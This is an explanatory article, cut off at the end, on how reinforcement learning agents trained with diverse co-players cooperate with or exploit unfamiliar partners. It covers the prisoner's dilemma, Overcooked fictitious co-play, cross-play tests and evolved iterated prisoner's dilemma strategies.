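# Cooperation and exploitability in agents trained with diverse co-players

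## Cooperation, exploitation and how both are measured with unfamiliar partners

In multi-agent learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, several computer programs called agents learn to act in a shared setting. Agents that learn together tend to adapt to one another and do badly with anyone else, so many researchers train an agent with varied partners and hope that it will cooperate with partners it has never met. When all players want the same thing, cooperating with a stranger is a matter of competence. When their interests partly conflict, the agent might cooperate with a stranger, defect (take the selfish option at the stranger's expense), or cooperate so freely that a selfish stranger can exploit it. The outcome depends a good deal on who the strangers are and what the experimenter scores.

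In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The resulting rule of behaviour is its policy. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines a policy as a mapping from each state of the environment to probabilities over the available actions. A co-player is any other agent in the same game, whether partner or rival. Self-play is play between agents that trained together, often copies of a single agent. Population training instead draws an agent's training partners from a set of different policies. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a popular version in which a single agent learns a best response to self-play agents taken from different stages of their learning. A best response is the policy that collects the most reward against a given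 partner or mixture of partners. A held-out partner is a co-player that the agent meets only in testing.

### Three games and the best reply in each

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how far the players' interests agree. At one end, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. The simplest case is the common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. At the other end, one player's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range in between, and three small ones appear throughout the literature. Each has two players, who simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are the agent's own payoffs.

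| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Defect | Cooperate |

The prisoner's dilemma values are those of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The other two rows follow *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Its prisoner's dilemma gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5, which doesn't change the best replies. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear is present when mutual defection yields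 a higher payoff than cooperating with a defector. Chicken has only greed, the stag hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

The same behaviour towards a stranger means different things in different games. An agent that defects in a stag hunt may only be cautious, since it would have earned more by cooperating with a partner it could count on. In chicken, giving way is the best reply to a partner who is sure to defect. Of these three games, only the prisoner's dilemma makes defection the better choice whatever the partner does, and two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

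### What repetition changes

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the players meet repeatedly, other equilibria appear. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered it in Axelrod's tournament. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that each entry played 200-move games against every other entry, itself and a random program, and that tit-for-tat won.

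Whether tit-for-tat is stable depends on the probability δ that each round is followed by another. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round. A player who switches to permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is no better than cooperating once δ reaches 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and remains profitable until δ reaches 2/3. From there on, neither deviation is profitable and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Axelrod writes in *How to Promote Cooperation* that cooperation based on reciprocity can be stable if "the shadow of the future" is long enough.

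Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Against a partner who defects in every round, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and brings no later benefit, so constant defection is the best response to itself at every value of δ. Game theorists call the general results folk theorems, and Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses how many equilibria they establish.

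Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that an agent needs some memory to reward past cooperation, but that constant defection by all players remains an equilibrium even with memory. They show that in the simplest repeated prisoner's dilemma, with one round of memory, learning can be drawn more strongly to constant defection than to the equilibria that maintain cooperation. An agent that ends up defecting may therefore have learned well, given the partners it had.

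### Three tests

An agent cooperates conditionally if it cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who do not. Testing for this requires three separate measurements.

The reciprocator test measures what the agent earns with a partner whose cooperation depends on the agent's earlier moves, such as tit-for-tat. The defector test measures how much less the agent earns against a partner who always defects than it could have secured for itself. The cooperator test pairs the agent with a partner who always cooperates and measures mainly the partner's payoff, which shows how the agent treats someone who will never retaliate.

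A ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows why one average cannot replace them. Each cell gives the agent's total, with the partner's in brackets.

| Agent | With always-cooperate | With always-defect | With tit-for-tat | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 (30) | 0 (50) | 30 (30) | 20 |
| Always-defect | 50 (0) | 10 (10) | 14 (9) | 24.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 (30) | 9 (14) | 30 (30) | 23 |

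With one partner of each kind, the constant defector has the highest average score. With a second tit-for-tat partner, it has the lowest, at 22, compared with 22.5 for always-cooperate and 24.75 for tit-for-tat. In a pool of four unconditional cooperators and five tit-for-tat players, all three agents average exactly 30, so a reader given only that average could not tell an exploitable agent from one that exploits others.

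If the training pool contains no defectors, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat earn the same total reward, so training does not favor tit-for-tat, even though it is the one that can defend itself. An agent trained in such a pool might still retaliate against a selfish stranger, but it would not have been rewarded for retaliating during training.

The other two tests already distinguish the agents in the table, but the cooperator test is still needed to detect agents that exploit unconditional cooperators. For example, a prober might defect in round one and cooperate in round two. If its partner did not retaliate for the first defection, the prober defects from then on; if the partner did retaliate, the prober keeps cooperating for as long as the partner reciprocates. Over ten rounds it earns 29 with tit-for-tat and 8 with the constant defector, so on those two tests it looks almost like an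 ideal reciprocator. With the unconditional cooperator, however, it earns 48 and leaves its partner 3. Its average across the three partners is 28.3, higher than that of any agent in the table. Whether this exploitation is a fault depends on whether one judges it by the agent's interests or its partner's. Constant defection is the selfish best response to a partner that never retaliates, and training an agent on its own reward alone favors that behavior.

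Lerer and Peysakhovich used similar tests in Coins, a game in which two players on a small grid earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other picks up a coin of that player's colour. Their own agent extends tit-for-tat to games where no single move is labelled "cooperate". It has two policies, a cooperative one trained on the players' summed rewards and a selfish one trained on selfish rewards, and it starts with the cooperative one. It continually estimates how much the partner has gained by departing from cooperative play. When this estimate passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

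Each policy was scored on three measures. The first, "safety", is the defector test, which takes what the policy earns against a defector and subtracts what a defector earns against another defector. The cooperative policy scored −58 and the tit-for-tat agent −16, while the selfish policy scores zero by construction. The second is what the policy earns when playing against itself, which was 68 for the cooperative policy, 63 for the tit-for-tat agent and 2 for the selfish policy. The third is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the policy than by defecting against it. Only the tit-for-tat agent had a positive score, 33, compared with −41 for the cooperative policy and −58 for the selfish one. An agent that can forgive will take a small loss on safety, such as the tit-for-tat agent's −16, because it loses something each time it gives a defector another chance.

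### Two meanings of exploitability

In mixed-motive games, the relevant sense of exploitability is how much less an agent earns with a selfish partner than it could have guaranteed itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 a round by defecting. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, always-cooperate therefore earns 10 less than the guarantee, and tit-for-tat earns 1 less. In chicken, an agent can also guarantee itself 1 a round, but by cooperating. An agent that gives way to a constant defector there has zero exploitability on this measure, even though its partner earns 4 a round to its 1. When the conflict is over how to divide the payoff, a report of exploitability therefore needs to include the partner's payoff as well.

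Exploitability has an older and stricter meaning in two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the amount an optimal policy guarantees, called the game value, minus what the policy in question earns against an opponent playing a best response to it, averaged over the two players. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that does best for itself also does the agent the most harm, so one number measures both. In a mixed-motive game, the opponent that does best for itself can be quite different from the one that does the most harm. If a repeated game is long enough and its length is uncertain, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, which leaves tit-for-tat with 3 a round. A constant defector hurts tit-for-tat but also does worse for itself, collecting 14 over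 ten rounds where a cooperator would have collected 30.

As in zero-sum games, testing an agent against a fixed opponent can badly understate its weakness. Timbers and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a strong opponent, but a second learner trained specifically to beat it won 4.46 summed over the two seats, close to the exact maximum of 4.78. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a similar test in Coins by freezing one player's policy and training a new selfish learner against it. The new learner exploited the pure cooperator, but against the tit-for-tat agent it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more. Testing against a constant defector is therefore a minimum standard, because an agent can pass that test and still be exploited by a partner that cooperates just often enough to keep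 the agent cooperating.

### Who counts as a stranger

The least demanding test pairs agents with new partners drawn from the training pool. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) comes close to this, training agents against randomly generated fixed strategies and then measuring them against particular fixed ones. The agents may not have met a given test partner before, but they have trained with partners of that kind. The best response to a mixed pool also depends on its proportions of each strategy, so good results with new draws are weak evidence of how agents would do in a population with more defectors.

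Cross-play, meaning play between agents that trained separately, is a harder test. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players who pull the same lever share a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play pairs settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 and score 1.0 together, but separately trained pairs have no common way to choose among the nine, so their expected score is about 0.11. The paper's method, other-play, trains an agent to do well when its partner may have relabelled the interchangeable options, and the agent picks the 0.9 lever every time.

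Such experiments are usually summarized by the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score, where a small gap means that agents do as well with unseen partners as with familiar ones. For convenience, most studies get their "separately trained" agents by running the same code with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this is sufficient for other-play in one cooperative game, Yokai. They built 22 variants of the training code, kept the 11 that played competently, and found average cross-play scores of 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 across variants, which is no meaningful difference. This suggests that coding details matter little in that setting, but the test did not cover partners trained with a different method. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025)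 adds 40 agents from four self-play methods to include such partners.

All of these are common-payoff studies, and the gap between self-play and cross-play scores is not informative outside them. Two constant defectors that trained separately earn 1 a round with each other, the same as each earns with its own copy, so the gap is zero. It is also zero for two unconditional cooperators, even though any selfish stranger could exploit them. When players share a reward, a high cross-play score always means success, because nobody can do well at a partner's expense. In a mixed-motive game, a high score with strangers may come from cooperating with them or exploiting them, and a low score may come from being exploited or refusing to deal with them. The Melting Pot benchmark places the agents under test, its focal population, among a background population of unfamiliar agents, so it is especially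 important to know how the background agents behave.

Designed bots provide that knowledge. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) uses the classic always-cooperate, always-defect, random and tit-for-tat bots, together with bots that change their behavior after a delay. Because the experimenter wrote each bot's rule, a score against it has a clear interpretation, and the three tests above all rely on such bots. However, four or five simple rules cover few of the ways a stranger might behave, and a broad training pool may already contain very similar ones.

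People are the most demanding unfamiliar partners because they adapt within a game and bring expectations from outside it. Hu and colleagues use cross-play partly as a proxy for play with humans. They also report a preliminary result that other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with humans in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Hanabi players share a score, so humans have no reason to exploit the agents, but drivers in traffic do. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that managed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, some of whom only inched forward at an intersection.

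## Overcooked: population training when all players share one reward

Overcooked is a two-player cooking game, adapted from a commercial video game, that researchers often use to test cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three tomatoes (onions in some versions) into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a delivery point. Both chefs receive the same reward for each soup. Even with the same reward, strangers find it hard to coordinate, because they move through the same narrow space and can divide the jobs in many ways.

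*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) aimed to train an agent that could play this game with people it had never met, without learning from recordings of people. Its method, fictitious co-play, tries to prepare the agent for two kinds of variation among partners. Partners follow different conventions. For example, two chefs who meet head-on can pass on the left or on the right, and either works if they choose the same side. Partners also differ in skill, and a good teammate should be able to help a beginner as well as an expert.

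### Building the pool of partners

Training has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn the game separately in self-play. They differ only in the random seed that sets the starting values of their neural networks, but because they never play each other, they can settle on different conventions. Strouse and colleagues kept three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned about half its final reward, and one from the end of training. The earlier checkpoints add less skilled partners to the pool without extra training.

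In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 96 policies. If J(π, ρ) is the expected reward when the agent's policy π meets a partner ρ, the agent is trained to find the π with the highest average J(π, ρ) over the pool, which is a best response to the pool as a whole. The partners are now frozen, so only the agent adapts, whereas in self-play both sides can drift into a shared habit. The agent's network has a memory, so it can work out during a game what sort of partner it has.

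Strouse and colleagues compared the result with three baselines that used the same learning algorithm and network. The first was plain self-play. The second was population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs. Agents in a common-payoff game have a strong incentive to converge on one way of playing, which can limit the variety in such a population. The third, behavioral cloning play, first trains a model to imitate recorded human games and then trains an agent with that model as its partner.

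### Scores with held-out agents and with people

The held-out agents came in three groups: a model that imitates human players, built from recordings that no agent had trained on; 60 self-play agents with varied skill levels and network designs; and a few untrained agents. Fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than all three baselines with every group. It beat even behavioral cloning play when paired with the imitation model, although only behavioral cloning play had trained with that kind of partner.

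Strouse and colleagues also varied the pool to find out which part of the training method mattered. The table gives the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

| Held-out partner | Fictitious co-play | Without early and middle checkpoints | With varied networks added | With varied networks instead of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
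| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled partners from the training pool cuts the score with the imitation model by more than half, and varying the network designs makes up only part of the loss. The number of self-play agents matters less. With the imitation model, a pool built from 4 of them gave 8.4 soups, 16 gave 10.2 and 128 gave 10.8.

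Some of these groups are more familiar to the agent than others. An untrained network behaves more or less at random, so a new one closely resembles the 32 untrained partners already in the pool, and the mixed-skill group was produced in nearly the same way as the pool. Of the three, the imitation model gives the best evidence of how well the agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners, though the study with people gives better evidence still.

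For that study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants online. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and earned ten cents for every soup the team delivered. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the baselines (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, clearly over self-play but only slightly over behavioral cloning play (p = 0.047).

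The recorded games suggest some reasons. In kitchens with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favored one. The fictitious co-play agent also moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, which Strouse and colleagues take as a sign that it got stuck behind its partner less often. Several participants complained about partners that stood in the way or wouldn't adapt.

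### Why a shared reward removes exploitation

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of the agent and its partner. In a common-payoff game, J₁ = J₂ for every pair of policies, so a selfish partner that maximizes J₂ also maximizes J₁. The better the partner is at maximizing its own return, the more it helps the agent. A clumsy or spiteful partner can still lower the score, but it loses exactly as much as the agent does.

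This is why fictitious co-play can leave out everything that the previous section's tests were designed to detect. The agent doesn't need to guard against defectors, because nobody gains by defecting. It also doesn't need to reciprocate, because withholding help to punish a partner would reduce its own reward just as much. Training it only on its own return is enough, since its partner has no separate interests to neglect. The ten cents per soup gave the human participants the same shared incentive.

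A low score in such a game therefore means that the players failed to coordinate. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these failures in Overcooked happen because an unfamiliar partner moves a little differently and leaves things in different places, which puts the agent in a situation it never saw in training and hasn't learned to handle. The more common explanation is that the players have incompatible conventions, as in the game of ten levers.

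To test this, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play that started from situations collected when the first ten played with one another. The second group saw more situations but still never trained with a different partner, so they had no chance to agree on conventions. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where each chef can reach only part of the equipment, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8. It fell from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring.

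Forced Coordination fits their argument very well, but Coordination Ring fits it less well. In Coordination Ring, the chefs block each other unless both circle in the same direction, which is a convention, and more than half of the gap remained even though the average cross-play score doubled. Both causes seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on the kitchen. The result may also help explain why untrained partners were so useful in fictitious co-play, since a partner that acts at random produces many unusual situations.

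### The same recipe in a prisoner's dilemma

None of this carries over to a mixed-motive game. Suppose an experimenter used the same training method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. An untrained partner that picks its moves at random cooperates about half the time, whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs per round are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Agent earns | Random partner earns |
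|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0.5 |

Training the agent on its own return would move it from the first row to the second. Its score would double, and its partner would lose 3.5 points a round. If the fully trained partners had learned to always defect, as self-play agents in this game often do, the agent's best response to them would also be to defect. Training with beginners, which teaches an Overcooked agent to help weak partners, would teach an agent in this game to exploit them.

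In both Overcooked and the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter would see the agent's average score with held-out partners rise. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the partner's payoff or a record of the moves would show that the rise came from exploitation. If the pool contained enough reciprocators, the best response might instead be to cooperate conditionally. Researchers have since applied fictitious co-play to social dilemmas with partners whose social preferences vary.

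### Diverse co-players in four kinds of game

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) directly compared games of different types. They trained agents in populations of 1 (self-play), 2, 4 or 8, then mixed agents from different populations. All members of a population learned together, as in population play, so the study did not test fictitious co-play.

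| Game | Players' interests | Test | Effect of a larger training population |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Mixed-motive, six players | One agent joins five from another population | No detectable effect on the agent's reward |
| Traffic Navigation | Coordination, eight players with separate goals | One agent joins seven from another population | No detectable effect on the agent's reward |
| Overcooked | Common payoff, two players | One agent from each population | Higher reward (p = 0.008) |
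| Capture the Flag | Two competing teams of two | One population against another | Skill rating rises from 751 for self-play to 1123 for populations of 8 |

In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues also tried populations of 16, which reached a rating of 1145. In that game and in Overcooked, the largest gain came from going from one agent to two.

McKee and colleagues measured how often two randomly chosen members of a population would act differently in the same situation. This rate rose with population size in all four games, so the two null results did not come from a lack of variety.

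The study doesn't support the conclusion that diverse co-players help when interests agree and do nothing when they conflict. Traffic Navigation, like HarvestPatch, showed no effect, even though its players mostly just need to avoid collisions, which cost both sides a point. Capture the Flag showed a large benefit despite fierce conflict between the teams. In HarvestPatch, every agent learned from its own reward alone, so larger populations may have held more ways of being selfish without holding any agents with different motives. The score was also the tested agent's own reward, so the null result doesn't show what happened to the other five players.

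A second experiment in the same study bears more directly on the contrast between the two kinds of game. McKee and colleagues varied the number of levels (different maps or kitchens) that single self-play agents trained on, from 1 to 10,000, and again mixed the resulting agents. In Overcooked, scores on levels that neither agent had seen rose with the number of levels each partner had trained on. In HarvestPatch, agents scored best when they had trained on one level and joined a group that had trained on 10,000. They scored worst when they had broad training and joined a group with narrow training.

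The rules of HarvestPatch may explain this. Players earn 1 point for each apple they pick, and apples grow back only if others remain nearby. A picked apple has a 2.5% chance per step of returning when its patch still holds at least three, a 0.1% chance when only one is left, and no chance once the patch is empty. Taking the last apple therefore earns one player a point but destroys the patch for everyone for the rest of the game. A greedy agent would do very well among restrained ones, and a restrained agent would do badly among greedy ones, which matches the results. McKee and colleagues report rewards here but not how the agents harvested, so greed is a plausible explanation that their data can't confirm. Ranking agents by their own score with unfamiliar groups would still put the narrowly trained ones first, and in this game that might mean rewarding them for overharvesting at other players'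 expense.

### Partners who do half the job

Researchers still build partner pools much as Strouse and colleagues did. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, trains an agent with 16 self-play partners of varied style and skill, some of them intermediate checkpoints. It then tests the agent with a separate pool made by the same procedure, so the test partners are new to the agent but similar in kind to those it trained with.

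*PopGen* (2026) tests agents with scripted partners that do only part of the cooking. With a partner that filled the pot and started it but never served, a fictitious co-play agent delivered about 3 soups per game, compared with 5.6 for an ordinary self-play agent and 8.1 for PopPlay, the paper's own agent. When the partner filled the pot without starting it, the fictitious co-play agent didn't start it either, and delivered nothing. It generally stuck to handling dishes, and did little when the partner was already doing that.

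A pool of partners taken from different stages of self-play varies in skill, but it may include few partners that reliably do half the recipe and leave the rest. An agent can be robust to differences in skill without being robust to differences in how partners divide the work, and vice versa. Because the players share one reward, a failure to coordinate lowers both players' reward equally. A fixed habit that would invite exploitation in a mixed-motive game only reduces the number of soups the pair makes in Overcooked.

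### Many kitchens, one partner

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* varies the environment instead of the partner, training a single agent by self-play across a huge range of randomly generated tasks. A toy game shows why this might help with unfamiliar partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different goal squares. If the squares never move, each self-play pair can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when two separately trained agents have both learned to go up. If the squares and starting positions change every game, no such rule works for long, so the agent has to respond to where its partner is going. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where a perfectly responsive agent would have scored 0.955.

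In Overcooked, the comparison included fictitious co-play and E3T, a form of self-play that mixes random moves into one partner's behavior and adds a network to predict what the partner will do. Both had trained on one kitchen at a time, and both scored zero on 100 new kitchens, though neither was designed for new kitchens. More surprisingly, cross-environment agents also had higher cross-play scores on the five standard kitchens, even though only the other methods had trained on them.

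Eighty people then played with the agents in two of those kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. But participants rated the cross-environment agents as less frustrating than E3T and better at adapting to their partners, and these agents bumped into people less often. The shared score evidently left out something people cared about. A common payoff rules out exploitation only in terms of that payoff, and an agent can still raise the team's score in ways its human partner finds unpleasant.

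Varied partners and varied kitchens can each help, but the first attempt to combine them did not do better than either alone. When the cross-environment researchers added E3T's noisy partners to their training, the average cross-play score on the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that so much variation at once needed larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) successfully combined partner and environment diversity in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six self-play agents across many generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these checkpoints as partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's move. When they removed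 this prediction task, cross-play scores dropped.

Their experiments also show that self-play agents trained on many kitchens still form conventions. In Coordination Ring, some preferred to move clockwise and others counterclockwise. In a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, cross-environment agents coped well with new goal locations but scored only about half as much as the combined method when the partner was also new.

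Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one short game with each of six agents. The combined method had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It did this without an unusually varied pool of training partners. On a measure of how differently the partners act in the same situation, its pool scored 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.31 and well below the 0.43 of CoMeDi, which deliberately trains partners to play differently. The methods differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that variety is unimportant, only that a more varied pool doesn't guarantee a better teammate. E3T, which had outscored the cross-environment agents with people in the 2025 study, was not among the six, so it is still unknown whether the combined method would beat it with human partners.

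## Prisoner's dilemma strategies evolved against more than 170 opponents

An agent trained with only random partners and constant defectors learns to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) instead trained strategies against more than 170 others, including many that reward cooperation and punish defection. As in fictitious co-play, the partners stayed fixed during training, and the strategy being trained was scored only on its own payoff.

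The method goes back to Axelrod's tournaments, which ranked entries by average payoff. Tit-for-tat won both the first tournament and the second, which had 63 entries. Entrants in the second didn't know how long the games would last. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the second tournament's surviving code and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate strategy related to it won 31%. They also found that the original field was especially favorable to tit-for-tat. For the reruns they used Axelrod-Python, an open-source library that implements strategies from the research literature and from volunteers. Harper and colleagues had taken their opponents from the same library.

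### Tables, machines and networks

A strategy chooses its next move based on the history of a match, and Harper and colleagues tried several ways of representing strategies. Their most successful lookup table uses the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two and the strategy's own last two. Each of these six moves is either cooperation or defection, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, and the table lists a move for each. That allows 2⁶⁴ different tables, too many to try one by one. A variant called Gambler lists a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move, although 52 of the 64 probabilities in one trained version were 0 or 1.

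In a finite state machine, the current internal state and the partner's last move determine the next move and the next state. A machine with 16 states can react differently to a partner's first and third defections. Hidden Markov models work similarly but move between states at random, with trained probabilities. The neural networks take 17 inputs, including the latest moves, the running totals of cooperation and defection, and the round number. Five nodes in the single hidden layer were enough for good results.

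Most of the training was evolutionary. By default, 40 candidates played the opponents many times, the ten best survived, and altered or recombined copies of them replaced the rest. This was repeated for 500 generations. The Gamblers were trained with a related search method, particle swarm optimization. Harper and colleagues call both methods reinforcement learning, but the strategies don't learn during a match. Each finished strategy is a fixed rule that can respond to what the partner does.

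### Results with and without noise

The test was a tournament of 176 strategies in matches of 200 rounds, repeated 50,000 times. A second version added noise, giving each move a 5% chance of being flipped. The table shows average points per round, where mutual cooperation throughout a match would earn 3.

| Strategy | Origin | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table (six moves) | Trained without noise | 2.955 | Outside the top 15 |
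| Hidden Markov model | Trained without noise | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| 16-state machine | Trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine | Trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Neural network (five nodes) | Trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS | Designed for noise | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Omega tit-for-tat | Designed for noise | 2.841 | 2.387 |

Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat never won a repetition. With noise, the best strategy was DBS, a human-designed strategy that continually analyzes its opponent. Noise hurt the lookup table's performance most, probably because the last two rounds of a noisy match are a confusing mix of probes, apologies and retaliation. The two noise-trained strategies in the table performed only slightly worse when the noise was removed, so training with noise was safer.

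### How the winners treat cooperators

The top strategies cooperate with one another, earning close to 3 points a round. They never defect first, so without noise they also keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn them 5 points a round.

An agent trained purely on its own payoff could raise that payoff from 3 to 5 per round by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. But it can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a reciprocator without defecting, and the library contains strategies such as Grudger, which answers a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. That lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 1. If these were the only two kinds of partner, and matches were long, testing partners by defecting would raise the agent's average payoff only when unconditional cooperators outnumbered Grudgers. Harper and colleagues also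 suspect that harsh retaliators in the pool helped to keep exploitative strategies from emerging.

This kind of restraint can be fragile. One of the Gamblers, which came tenth in the noise-free tournament, bases its move only on the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates 52% of the time after the partner alone defected and 12% of the time after mutual defection, and never cooperates after it alone defected. Without noise, it defects alone only against partners that have already defected, so its training never included an unconditional cooperator's response to defection. Against an unconditional cooperator in a game with 5% noise, it keeps defecting after its first accidental defection until another accident returns it to cooperation, and in the long run it cooperates in only about 44% of rounds.

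The trained strategies also earn more than tit-for-tat from partners that play badly. Against a partner that alternates between cooperation and defection regardless of its opponent's moves, tit-for-tat averages 2.5 points a round over a long match, while constant defection averages 3. A strategy that cooperates until its partner defects, recognizes the pattern and then keeps defecting gets nearly all of that extra half point without defecting first.

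Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, looked for this behavior in a tournament of 204 strategies. They built on work on zero-determinant strategies, some of which are extortionate. An extortionate strategy enforces s − 1 = χ(t − 1), where s is the extorter's average payoff, t is the partner's, and χ is greater than 1. The extorter's gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is therefore χ times the partner's. From the record of each match, they estimated how often a strategy cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then measured how far these rates were from those of the nearest extortionate strategy.

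The top scorers behaved extortionately toward a number of the lower-ranked strategies but not toward one another. Strategies that extorted everyone ranked low, though counting matches won would have nearly reversed the ranking. One with χ = 2 outscored its partner in 85% of its matches but finished 200th, because it spent about 65% of its rounds in mutual defection. The trained lookup table finished first despite winning only 23% of its matches.

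### Familiar opponents

These tests provide little evidence of how the strategies perform against unfamiliar opponents, because most of the test opponents had also been training opponents. Harper and colleagues trained most of their strategies on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other strategies, then tested them in a tournament drawn from a later version. The trained strategies also played each other in that tournament. Strategies that know the length of the match could appear in training but not in the test. A few test opponents were therefore new, but the results don't separate scores against them from scores against the rest.

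The tournament therefore mainly measures how well evolution found a good response to a known mixture of partners. It found a very good one, which for this mixture was conditional cooperation. Harper and colleagues note that the best parameters depend on the pool of opponents.

### A handshake, move by move

*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) used opponents from the same library but trained strategies to take over a population. In its model, a Moran process, a fixed number of individuals, N, all play one another. One individual, drawn with probability proportional to its total payoff, produces a copy of itself, which replaces an individual drawn at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left. A lone newcomer with neither advantage nor disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N.

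Knight and colleagues evolved three finite state machines, TF1, TF2 and TF3, against 150 opponents. Each trial began with a population split evenly between copies of the candidate and copies of one opponent. For TF1, the population had 12 members, so five of a candidate's eleven initial partners were its own copies, and it gained a great deal from cooperating with them.

TF1 evolved a handshake, an opening sequence that identifies copies of itself. It cooperates twice and then defects. If the partner has made the same three moves, TF1 cooperates from round four onward but retaliates if the partner later defects. With almost every other opponent, it never settles into cooperation. The table shows ten rounds, with C for cooperation, D for defection, and TF1's move first. It assumes that TF1 defects in every round after the handshake fails.

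| Partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds 5–10 | TF1's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another TF1 | C, C | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 28 | 28 |
| Tit-for-tat | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D | 18 | 13 |
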